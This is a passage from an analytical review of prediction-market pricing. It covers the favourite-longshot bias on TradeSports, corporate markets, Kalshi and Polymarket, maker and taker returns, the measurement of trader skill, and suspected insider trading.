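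Economists usually expect such errors to be smaller in a liquid market, where large trades cost little and prices are therefore cheaper to correct. Tetlock measured liquidity by the spread, the number of standing offers and the volume of trade, and found no such benefit. In sports contracts with a spread of 1 cent or less, buyers of contracts at 40 cents or more did 3.7 cents better on average than buyers of cheaper ones. When the spread was above 5 cents, the difference was 2.9 cents. The bias was larger in the more liquid half in five of the six comparisons, which covered both kinds of contract and all three measures. Most of the differences could be due to chance, but together they make a large benefit from liquidity unlikely. Page and Clemen found no significant relation between volume and calibration.

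Prices in liquid markets were also closer to 50 cents, which Tetlock interpreted as a sign that they contained less information about the outcome. But close games might simply attract more traders. To address this, he looked at changes in liquidity that coincided with trading on unrelated events, such as a drop in activity on share-index contracts while people were busy with sport. The relation remained in four of six tests and was strongest for financial contracts. This method relies on unrelated trading affecting the information in prices only through liquidity, so it would fail if the best-informed traders were the ones distracted.

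Tetlock thought the cause was makers who leave their offers in place when news arrives. Suppose a maker has offered to buy a team's contract at 58 cents, and the other side scores. The contract is now worth 50 cents, and the first taker to react sells it to the maker for 58. If thousands of similar offers are waiting, takers must fill them all before the price can fall. In bursts of rapid trading during events, takers gained 1.1 cents per contract on sport and 1.4 on share indices, and makers lost as much. Before events began, makers generally made a profit.

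The takers also tended to trade against the favourite-longshot bias, selling cheap contracts and buying expensive ones. Makers were the buyers in 55.6% of the volume in sports contracts priced between 20 and 40 cents. Their standing offers absorbed sales that would otherwise have pushed the price down, though the makers did not seem to seek out longshots, at least in the financial markets.

Tetlock excluded contracts with less than $100 of volume or spreads above 10 cents, so he compared fairly liquid markets with very liquid ones. These results therefore do not show that a market with no trade would do just as well. The planted errors on Manifold faded faster in busier markets, but those errors came from outside and pushed prices both up and down. Higher volume on TradeSports may have brought in both more informed traders and more people who misprice longshots.

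Other records from sports exchanges show no consistent direction of bias. *The Tradesports NFL Prediction Market* (O'Connor and Zhou, 2008) examined 1,587 contracts on the margin of victory in American football games in the 2005–06 season. It found no favourite-longshot bias, but the market underestimated the favoured team's chances by about 10% at all odds. On a betting exchange for association football, Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) found the reverse bias, with favourites too expensive both before and during matches.

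### Markets inside companies

Employers can run markets on questions that no public exchange would list, such as whether a project will finish on time. But few people can take part, the prizes are small, and employees may want a price to make their own work look good. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate they call Firm X. A draft of the paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and gives detailed results.

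| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Reward | Raffle for $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for a few $100 gift cards | Recognition for the best traders |

The markets did better than the companies' own forecasts. At Ford, where specialists predict weekly sales to plan production, the market's average squared error was about 25% lower, which makes the typical error about 14% smaller. The comparison covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The improvement was 27% at Google and 8% to 9% at Koch, and chance is a much less likely explanation there. However, neither company had a formal forecast, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred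 one from how a manager or other expert had divided the possible results into equally likely ranges when setting up the market. These experts may have put less effort into choosing the ranges than Ford's specialists put into their forecasts.

Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about deadlines. A 50-cent contract on a project finishing on time paid out only about 25% of the time, according to regression estimates, though this figure is rough because it comes from 38 markets. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to take the optimistic side, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to impress management. Mood probably explains some of the optimism. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual, and the effect vanished within a couple of days. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction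 Markets to Track Information Flows*, had already reported that newly hired employees were among the optimists.

At the extremes, Google's prices showed the opposite of the favourite-longshot bias. In a market with five possible outcomes, the estimates imply that a 5-cent contract was worth about 7.5 cents and a 60-cent contract about 50 cents. Cowgill and Zitzewitz called this puzzling, since most theories predict the reverse, and suggested that traders overreacted to news or underestimated the experts who had set the ranges. Random error may also explain the pattern, because it makes prices look too extreme, as it did the forecaster's answers in the earlier example.

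The bias shrank as trading went on, which fits that explanation. In the first two trades of each contract, more than half of the distance between the price and an equal split among the outcomes was error. That share fell to a third in the 26th to 50th trades and to 4% after the 200th. However, only 17 markets had more than 200 trades, and they may have been about easier subjects.

Prices at the other two companies, Koch and Ford, varied in accuracy. Koch's were close to correct at all levels throughout. In Ford's sales markets, as in Google's markets, prices were too far from their starting points. In 48 Ford markets on whether focus groups would like new car features, prices stayed much too close to 50 cents, where the software had opened them. Contracts on features that divided employees remained expensive even after 100 trades, though those features seem never to have reached the required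 score. After about two weeks, Ford began to settle new contracts at the final market price instead of the focus-group result, so there is no record of whether these errors would have faded.

The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had essentially disappeared by the end of the period covered by the data. Experienced traders and those with good past results bet against the biases and made money, while unsuccessful traders were less likely to return. This is good evidence that practice and selection can improve prices, even with tiny rewards. The evidence applies best to companies that ask similar questions every week or quarter, where feedback is quick.

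A company may drop its market even if the market improves its forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. Google returned to the idea, starting a new internal market by the end of 2021, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

### Few independent events

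All these studies have many more trades than independent outcomes. A single closing level of the S&P 500 settled all eight contracts in the 2003 table. Tetlock's 46,670 contracts expired on only 1,122 days, and he allowed for correlation between contracts that expired on the same day. An American football season has fewer than 300 games, so O'Connor and Zhou's 1,587 contracts included several on the same game.

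Contracts with correlated outcomes provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose an exchange lists 50 contracts on upsets in different states, each at 5 cents, and the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.2. The share that pays out is then as uncertain as it would be with 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent contracts. The prices will look too high in most elections, when hardly any of the contracts pay, and too low in a landslide, when many pay at once.

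The shortage of data matters most at extreme prices. At 1 cent, a calibration slope of 1.3 implies a frequency of 0.25%, but 100 independent contracts would probably produce at most one payout whether the price was right or four times too high. Page and Clemen had only 597 independent competitions across all prices from 0 to 100 cents, and only six presidential elections had taken place since the Iowa market opened. The present exchanges provide far more data. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used more than 300,000 contracts from Kalshi alone in *Makers and Takers*.

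## Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Buyers of very cheap contracts have lost money overall on both Kalshi and Polymarket, but estimates of the loss differ widely. On Polymarket, the average return can be positive or negative depending on how researchers group the contracts. The estimates differ mostly because researchers average different things, leave out different prices and record prices at different times before the outcome.

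### Cheap and expensive contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts in 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 until April 2025. For each contract, they took the last price before the market closed and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals back to ten days earlier. They also counted the matching "no" price for each. They left out markets open for less than a day, contracts with under $1,000 of trading and those with a final spread above 20 cents.

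On average, contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of the purchase price after fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small profits. The errors in the prices themselves were modest. A regression on all the "yes" prices implies that 5-cent contracts paid out about 3.4% of the time and 20-cent contracts about 18.9%. The calibration slope at 20 cents is only 1.05, much closer to 1 than the slopes on Intrade.

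A 5-cent contract that pays out 3.4% of the time loses 31%, so the average loss of 60% is probably due in large part to even cheaper contracts. Kalshi's prices were in whole cents, so nobody could buy a contract for less than 1 cent. If a contract's true chance of paying out was 0.2%, the buyer lost at least 80% on average, however well informed the traders were. Such contracts strongly affect the average because a 1-cent contract counts as much as a 10-cent one. Many of them probably come from the final prices, when the outcome was often nearly certain.

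The average gap between price and outcome shrank every day as closing approached, and fell most on the last day. The bias changed little over the same period. Each extra cent of price raised the average profit by 0.038 cents ten days before closing and by 0.036 cents at the final trade. These results are compatible because new information moves prices towards 0 or 100, where the gaps are smaller, even if contracts at any given price remain as overpriced as before.

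The interest traders lose by tying up money in a contract is far too small to explain a bias within ten days of closing. The bias also persisted in heavily traded contracts. It was somewhat larger in the fifth of contracts with the lowest volume, but differed little among the rest.

### Returns to makers and takers

Kalshi's records identify the maker and the taker in every trade. After fees, takers lost an average of 31.5% per contract and makers lost 9.6%. Both sides can show a loss, even though one side's loss is the other's gain before fees, because these figures are averages of percentages. If a 5-cent "yes" is worth 3 cents, its buyer loses 40% and the buyer of the 95-cent "no" gains 2.1%. The average is a 19% loss, although the two buyers together lose no money.

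Takers bought 56% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less, while makers bought a similar share of those that cost 90 cents or more. Makers who paid at least 50 cents earned 2.6% on average. Only takers paid fees at the time, but the fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, too little to explain most of the gap between makers' and takers' returns. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* puts retail takers' net losses at $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 15, 2026.

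Bürgi and colleagues explain the returns with a model in which traders disagree about the chance of an event and each buys one contract. Traders whose beliefs are furthest from the price become takers, who accept an existing offer because they don't want to risk missing what looks like a bargain. Those with less extreme beliefs post an offer at a price that is better for them, and in the version of the model the paper uses, it finds a taker 60% of the time. Takers therefore pay more and are more often wrong than the traders who post offers.

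Disagreement alone predicts that makers profit from takers' errors, and earn their highest percentage returns on cheap contracts. In fact, makers lost money on cheap contracts. To match this, Bürgi and colleagues assumed that the traders' mean belief lies somewhat closer to 50% than the truth:

mean belief = true chance + β × (50% − true chance)

With the preferred β of 0.09, traders in the model on average treat an event with a 5% chance as if it had a 9% chance. All the best-fitting versions had a β between 0.06 and 0.12, so a fairly small shared error is enough to produce large percentage losses. The model can't be used to determine whether traders believe the 9% or only act as if they did. It also leaves out the whole-cent rule, which by itself makes the cheapest contracts lose money for both makers and takers, so the estimate of β may include some of that rule's effect.

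The profits on expensive contracts may have been too small to attract professionals. Even in the busiest tenth of contracts, total trading averaged only $526,245. Risk may also have deterred them, since the return to makers who paid 50 cents or more had a standard deviation of 33%. Bürgi and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who rejects one such gamble should also reject a series of them, but it applies to adding bets of the same size. Splitting a fixed sum equally among 1,000 unrelated contracts would reduce the standard deviation to about 1%, well below the average gain. Finding that many unrelated contracts with enough willing sellers is a more serious obstacle.

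A third possibility is that traders did not know about the bias. It was smaller in the first four months of 2025 than in 2024, though the estimates are imprecise. Whelan predicted in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that both biases and fees would decline.

### Overpriced "yes" contracts

Some of Kalshi's pricing errors depend more on whether a contract is "yes" or "no" than on its price. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million trades in markets about a single person or company and markets about broad quantities such as inflation or a share index. In the first kind, "yes" cost too much at every price level, including the middle. Compressing prices towards 50% would instead have made expensive "yes" contracts too cheap.

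One market on a single name was about whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30 after his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and other members traded on the information. The market settled at "no". Makers risk losing to people with such knowledge, yet they earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets on single names, compared with 0.82 cents in broad ones. They won on 63.4% of the contracts, usually because they had sold "yes" to people who were too optimistic.

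These profits are consistent with the 9.6% average loss for makers in the earlier study. A maker who gains 2 cents on each of many 95-cent contracts and loses 2 cents on one 5-cent contract earns money overall, but the loss is 40% of the contract's price, while each gain is only about 2%.

### Grouping contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used about 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For every purchase in a settled market, they calculated the buyer's return before fees if the contract had been held until settlement. Those below 10 cents made up 18% of the purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent, or $274 million.

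Polymarket groups related contracts into events. The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The average return on longshots depends on whether each dollar, contract or event counts equally.

| Counted equally | Return below 10¢ | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90¢ and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
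| Contracts | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Events | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An example shows how the sign can change. Suppose every longshot on a site costs 5 cents, and the site has 100 small events with one longshot each and 20 large events with ten each.

| | Small events | Large events |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 100 | 20 |
| Number of longshots | 100 | 200 |
| Longshots that pay out | 6 | 7 |
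| Money spent, evenly across longshots | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Return | +20% | −30% |

The same purchases and outcomes give different average returns depending on how they are weighted. If each event counts equally, the average return is (100 × 20% − 20 × 30%) / 120, or +11.7%. If each longshot counts equally, 13 of 300 (4.3%) pay out, for a return of −13.3%. If each dollar counts equally, buyers gain $200 on the small events and lose $3,000 on the large ones, for a return of −25.5%.

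On Polymarket, weighting each event equally instead of each contract raised the average return by about 10 percentage points, because events with more contracts tended to have lower returns. Weighting the events by spending then lowered it by 23 points, because people spent more on longshots in events with poor returns. The relation between return and number of contracts was less regular than in the example. Events with one contract lost 2.3%, while those with two to five gained 47% on average. The events with two to five contracts made up only 9% of all events, but without them the average return across events would have been −0.4%.

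Average returns across contracts or events can also be positive when every purchase is fairly priced. Suppose 1,150 contracts cost 8 cents and people spend $1 on each. Then 100 of them rise to 50 cents, and 50 of these pay out. The other 1,050 fall to 4 cents, people spend another $1 on each, and 42 pay out. Both the 8-cent and 4-cent prices match the share of contracts that pay out, so buyers as a group break even. But the average return across contracts is +23%. Winning contracts tend to leave the cheap range early, so people make fewer cheap purchases of them, and counting contracts equally gives each of those purchases more weight.

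The return per dollar avoids this problem and is the best measure of what buyers lost, but its confidence interval is wide because a few events attracted much of the spending. Leaving out purchases at 2 cents or less gives a loss of 23.8% per dollar, with an interval from 12.8% to 34.7%. Because that interval excludes zero, this is stronger evidence of overpriced longshots than the headline figure. The loss per contract is less reliable. It became a gain of 30.7% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before the end of the data, while the loss per dollar hardly changed. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), a separate archive of Polymarket trades, also shows the usual poor returns on longshots.

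### Politics, crypto and sport

The evidence for overpriced longshots on Polymarket was strongest in politics and cryptocurrency. The table shows the average return on purchases at prices below 10 cents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Subject | Contracts counted equally | Dollars counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
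| Sport | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |
| Weather | −25.2% (−32.3 to −18.0) | +24.7% (+2.5 to +47.0) |

Favourites earned money in politics and crypto under both methods, but not consistently in sport. If people's general tendency to overweight small chances were enough to distort market prices, the distortion should appear in sport too. Polymarket's largest errors were also in the middle of the price range. With contracts counted equally, those at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. The error on longshots was smaller, at 0.23 points, but it produced a loss of 19.3% because the average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents per contract.

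### Fees, collateral and experience

Longshots lost money even in markets without a reported fee, which counts against the idea that they are overpriced only where fees discourage people from selling them. In those markets they lost 5.2% with contracts counted equally and 20.8% per dollar, though the interval for the per-dollar figure includes zero. In markets with a fee, they lost 13.0% with contracts counted equally but gained 10.0% per dollar. The two groups contain different events, so comparing them can't show how much a fee changes prices.

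Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether the cash needed to sell longshots explained the losses from buying them. Polymarket lets traders share collateral across outcomes in some events where only one outcome can win. Creating a "yes" and a "no" for each of three candidates would normally take $3, but $1 is enough to back one "yes" for each, since only one will pay. Longshot buyers lost 25.8 cents per dollar in events with shared collateral and 9.8 cents in those without it. The events differ in other ways and the estimates are imprecise, but the result does not support a simple collateral explanation.

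Inexperience doesn't account for the losses either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by past spending, how many months and markets they had traded in, and the time since their first trade. The least experienced fifth lost 38.3 cents per dollar on longshots, and the most experienced fifth lost 21.6 cents. When the researchers compared purchases in the same market, week and one-cent price range, the most experienced group did only 0.83 points better than average. This kind of experience may help, but the ranking is based on activity rather than skill.

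The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22.0%, about the same as the 20.3% that other accounts lost. A small group of regular longshot buyers therefore can't account for most of the losses, although they could still affect the prices everyone pays.

As on Kalshi, people who accepted offers (takers) did worse than those who posted them (makers). When each contract counted equally, takers lost 31.2% on longshots and makers lost 3.5%. The gap was much smaller per dollar, with takers losing 22.2% and makers 17.6%. Longshot losses were largest in the quarter of the sample with the most previous trading, at 28.7% per dollar.

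### Subject, horizon and trade size

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares calibration on the two exchanges using data up to the end of 2025. It excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95, so it provides little evidence about extreme longshots. The table shows the calibration slopes on Kalshi by time left until the market closed.

| Subject | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
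|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Political prices were compressed at nearly every horizon, and prices on most other subjects were more compressed at horizons longer than a month. A method that assumes no particular shape for the curve gave a similar result. Political contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at that price about 69%. On Polymarket, the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sport and crypto.

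The political result probably depends on fewer separate outcomes than one would expect from the number of trades. Kalshi's political trades came from 850 events, and many of these probably depended on the same national elections. When Le allowed for the links between trades in the same event, roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes was estimation noise, but the compression in politics remained.

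In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less well calibrated in larger trades, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Larger trades might be expected to have better prices because better-informed people make them, but trades in the larger group could still involve little money, since 101 contracts at 20 cents cost about $20. The gap persisted when Le compared trades at similar horizons and resampled whole events, but it was not reliable on Polymarket, so it doesn't show that bigger bets generally worsen prices.

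If a political contract costs 70 cents, correcting its price with a slope of 1.83 and a constant of zero gives an 83% chance of "yes". If "yes" is generally overpriced, the constant is negative and the chance is lower.

### Weather contracts in the final hours

Short-term weather prices have the opposite error. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, examined contracts on the highest daily temperature in ten cities, using 2,189 events from December 2025 to July 2026. Each event divided the possible temperatures into ranges, usually seven to eleven, with one contract for each.

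In the data up to May, contracts at 75 to 95 cents were overpriced during the last 12 hours before the day's peak temperature. At their prices six hours before the peak, they paid out about 10 percentage points less often than those prices implied. Contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by up to about 0.9 points, mostly 30 to 48 hours before the peak. Traders seem to have spread too much money across unlikely temperatures at first, and then become too sure of the most likely one.

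Qiu and Qiu used the July data to test a rule of buying "no" on the overpriced contracts. Betting against favourites would have earned 51% after fees, but the interval ran from about 2% to 103%. The rule made only 184 trades, some of them on the same event, and used prices averaged over an hour, which a trader might not have been able to get. Betting against longshots would have lost 0.2%. The evidence that favourites were mispriced is stronger than the evidence that betting against them was profitable, because Le also found that weather prices on Kalshi were too extreme at similar horizons.

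### Sports prices near the end of a game

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices were close to correct between 30 minutes and four hours before the end of a game, but in the last ten minutes they looked severely compressed towards 50 cents. The calibration slope in those minutes was 1.6 for basketball, 2.1 for baseball and 4.6 for hockey, where teams trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never won.

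Moshrefi suggests that people with losing positions overpay to insure themselves by buying the other side. That would make the leading team's contract too expensive, but in the data it is too cheap. A more likely explanation is that the study counts time back from the end of the game, and traders could not know in advance when the game would end.

Suppose a hockey team is a goal behind with eight minutes left in 100 games, and its contract correctly costs 20 cents. It equalises in 40 games and wins 20 of them in overtime. If overtime ends more than two minutes after the scheduled finish, trades made with eight minutes left no longer fall in the last ten minutes before the game ends. Only the 60 games the team lost in regular time remain in the sample, so its 20-cent contracts appear worthless. The same selection would affect basketball less, because a team can more easily come back and win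 before time runs out. This fits the order of the slopes, though it may not explain their full size.

### Combined bets

A combined bet, or parlay, pays only if several predictions all come true, so it can be a longshot even when each prediction is likely to be right. If ten teams each have an 80% chance of winning and the games are independent, the chance that all ten win is 10.7%. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, 87% of Kalshi's more than 7 million markets are automatically generated parlays.

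Moshrefi compared the price of each of 12,639 combined bets with the product of the separate prices of the bets in it. These bets were all on different games, each with 30 minutes to four hours left, when the separate prices were well calibrated.

| Number of predictions | Median price relative to the product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

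At the ten-prediction markup, the bet in the example would cost 13.1 cents instead of 10.7, and the buyer would lose 18% on average. There were fewer than 70 bets with more than ten predictions, so the last figure is uncertain. The markup may exist because sellers charge for risk or because buyers like large prizes, and it isn't possible to tell which from the prices alone.

The combined bets also won less often than their prices implied. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, so buyers lost about 20% of what they paid. But the average combined bet cost only about 3% more than the product of its parts' prices, so the markup can't explain most of that loss. The bets came from only 15 days, and many probably included the same popular teams. A few bad results for those teams could have made a large difference.

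### Agreement and conflict between the studies

The gap between the 60% loss on Kalshi and the 19.3% loss on Polymarket does not directly measure how the exchanges differ, because the Kalshi figure gives equal weight to every recorded price, while the Polymarket figure weights purchases by the money spent. The Kalshi figure also includes many prices from just before closing and comes from an exchange where nothing cost less than a cent. Fees explain little of the gap, since a taker who lost 60% before fees would have lost about 63% after them.

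The same error can also look much smaller as a slope than as a return. Le's slope of 1.06 for crypto on Polymarket seems close to perfect, but it means that a 5-cent contract pays out 4.2% of the time and loses about 16% on average. That is close to the 13% to 15% losses that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found.

Le found that Kalshi prices were by far the most compressed in politics, while Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker relation between price and profit there than in most other subjects. Differences in method probably explain part of this disagreement. Bürgi and colleagues looked no more than ten days ahead and counted each contract equally, whereas Le included much earlier trades and gave more weight to large ones. Counting trades equally reduced Le's political slopes by 0.33 on average. Bürgi and colleagues also found that political "yes" contracts were too expensive at almost every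 price, an error that a slope does not measure.

The weather results are easier to reconcile. When traders are overconfident in the most likely temperature, longshot bets against it are good value. Polymarket's weather longshots made money on average when each dollar spent counted equally, but lost money when each contract did. This may be because the average by contract gives more weight to the many unlikely temperatures on which people spent little.

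The evidence on sports partly conflicts. Le's slope of 1.06 for sports on Polymarket implies a loss of about 16% at 5 cents, but the average return across sports contracts was slightly positive, with an interval that excludes such a loss. The difference may arise because Le left out some prices and because averages across contracts are biased upward. Neither study supports a large bias in sports contracts close to the event.

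### Reading a 5-cent price

Suppose that, more than a month before an election result, a "yes" contract on a candidate costs 5 cents. With a constant of zero, Le's slope of 1.73 for such contracts on Kalshi implies a chance of 0.6%, and the average political slope of 1.45 on Polymarket implies 1.4%. If the contract had the same return as Polymarket's political longshots in general, its chance would be 2.7% based on their loss per dollar, or 4.2% based on their loss per contract. A reasonable estimate is about 2%, though anything from 1% to 4% is plausible.

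Now suppose a basketball team's contract costs 5 cents on Kalshi during the first half of a game. Moshrefi's results suggest that the team has about a 5% chance of winning, and Le's slope of 0.96 for sports contracts one to three hours before closing implies 5.6%. On these estimates, 100 contracts bought for $5 are worth about $2 in the election and $5 to $5.60 in the game. In both cases a taker also pays a 34-cent fee under Kalshi's standard formula.

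## Trading accounts: who makes the errors and who corrects them

Prices alone can't show which traders cause an error and which trade against it. In their 2004 survey, Wolfers and Zitzewitz argued that a market can be efficient even if many of its traders are irrational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade, which sets the price. In such a market, a fan who buys at any price doesn't make the price less accurate, because people who care only about profit keep selling to the fan until the price is right.

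The argument depends on how much money the profit-seekers have. When the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, every trader's errors affect it. Suppose fans hold 10% of the money and believe their team has a 25% chance of winning, while everyone else correctly believes 5%. A contract that pays $1 if the team wins then trades at 7 cents, and buyers lose 29% of their stake on average. To test the argument, researchers need records that follow individual traders and show how much each one stakes.

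### Partisan traders in Iowa

In 1992, Robert Forsythe and three colleagues proposed an explanation for the accuracy of the first Iowa market, which was open only to members of the university. Traders tended to buy contracts on the candidate they supported, but a small group who regularly posted offers close to the market price showed much less partisan bias. Forsythe and colleagues called them marginal traders and concluded that they, not the average participant, set the price.

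In *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), Kenneth Oliven and Thomas Rietz compared how often Iowa's makers and takers made mistakes that cost them money whatever they believed about the election. An Iowa trader could always buy a full set of contracts, one on each candidate, from the exchange for $1. Suppose that, in a race between two candidates, a contract on A is on offer at 55 cents and someone is bidding 48 cents for B. A trader who buys the set and sells B gets A for 52 cents, so paying 55 wastes 3 cents. Takers made such mistakes far more often than makers. Since makers' offers are the prices everyone sees, prices can be consistent with each other even when the typical taker is careless.

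This is good evidence that makers were more careful, but weaker evidence that they knew the odds, because a maker can avoid every such mistake and still price a candidate with a 3% chance at 6 cents. The Iowa markets in these studies were also tiny, with less than 0.01% of the trading volume of Kalshi's 2024 election markets, as Crane and Strumpf (2026) note in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*.

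### Separating skill from luck on Polymarket

Polymarket's public records link every trade to an account. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues used these records to study 1.72 million accounts, which traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. With that many accounts, some will make large profits by luck. According to Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), the researchers therefore compared each account's real profit with the profits from 10,000 random versions of its trades. In each version, they kept the events, prices, sizes and times the same but chose at random, for each event, whether to reverse the direction of the trades. An account counted as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

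A trader who makes ten unrelated even-money bets of the same size passes the test with nine wins, because random choices would win nine or more about 1% of the time. Eight wins fail, because random choices would win eight or more 5.5% of the time. If the trader instead buys 1,000 contracts at 5 cents in each of ten events and one event happens, the $500 stake doubles. But the test classes this trader as lucky, because half of the random versions are also on the winning side of that one event, and all of those make at least as much money.

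| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners took the remaining 69%.

About 5% of frequent traders would pass the test by luck alone, so the 3.14% figure isn't itself evidence of skill. Repeating the test on a second set of events gives better evidence. Of the accounts that passed on the first set, 44% passed again. The Jerusalem Post reports that only about 10% of mutual funds did so in a parallel test. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on the second set. Only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits passed the test at all.

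Gómez-Cram and colleagues divided the events at random, not by date, so an advantage that lasted only three months could appear in both sets. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) compared Polymarket traders' results from month to month and found only modest persistence. They warned that even this might result from which accounts were in the sample rather than from skill. That could happen if, for example, unsuccessful traders quit.

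Traders can pass the skill test in many ways. Nechepurenko's examples include a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, someone who models the weather, and someone who exploits price differences between exchanges. A trader who knows nothing about the events could also pass by selling overpriced longshots. If events priced at 5 cents happen 3% of the time, selling the same number of contracts on each of 400 unrelated events would probably be enough to pass.

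Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that whether skilled accounts were buying or selling on balance predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome. Prices were also closer to the outcome when skilled accounts made up more of the trading. Gómez-Cram adds, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, that the majority of accounts generate most of the volume but don't improve accuracy.

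These findings fit the marginal-trader argument but don't prove it. Accounts qualify as skilled because their trades matched outcomes, so their success at predicting is informative only for events that weren't used to select them. Skilled traders may also choose markets with plenty of good information, where prices would be more accurate anyway. And a market can be accurate on average while its longshots remain overpriced. Buyers of cheap contracts on Polymarket lost money overall during a period that included these three years.

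### How small the minority is

Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. In Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of them reported that about 40% of users were in profit. Much of the concentration of profits may reflect unequal stakes. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the top 1% of Polymarket accounts supply 79.2% of the money. If every winner earned the same percentage return, those who staked the most would still take most of the profits.

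Gómez-Cram and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for an informed minority and against the wisdom of crowds. But that minority is 3% of 1.72 million accounts, or more than 50,000, which many people would call a crowd. Likewise, if 40% of the 2.48 million accounts in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data are in profit, the top 1% of winners is about 10,000 accounts. Thousands of people who specialise in different subjects could together know a great deal that no small group of experts knows.

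This objection is reasonable for the exchange as a whole, but each price depends on the traders in its own market. The accounts in the study traded in 98,906 events, and the biggest traders were not active in all of them. Only three of the 100 accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. A presidential market may have thousands of skilled traders while a minor one has none. The number of accounts is also only a rough guide to the number of people, because one person may use several accounts and several people may share one.

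The skilled minority also needs other people to trade with. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* explains that when few uninformed people take part, informed traders earn less, and people have less reason to gather information. So a market open only to skilled traders would not necessarily have better prices.

### Inside information

Some successful traders may know things that the public doesn't. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant, with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he made about $410,000 from 13 trades he placed on Polymarket in the week before the operation.

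Gómez-Cram and colleagues' skill test can't identify someone who trades on a single event, so they searched for suspected insiders separately. They looked for accounts that opened in the seven days before an event, traded only in that event, made a profit of at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. They found 1,950 such accounts, with an average profit of $15,013, or about $29 million in total. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders, according to Digital Today. But the accounts were concentrated in particular events, and the researchers doubted that this trading could explain the accuracy of the whole exchange. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain the largest winners' profits.

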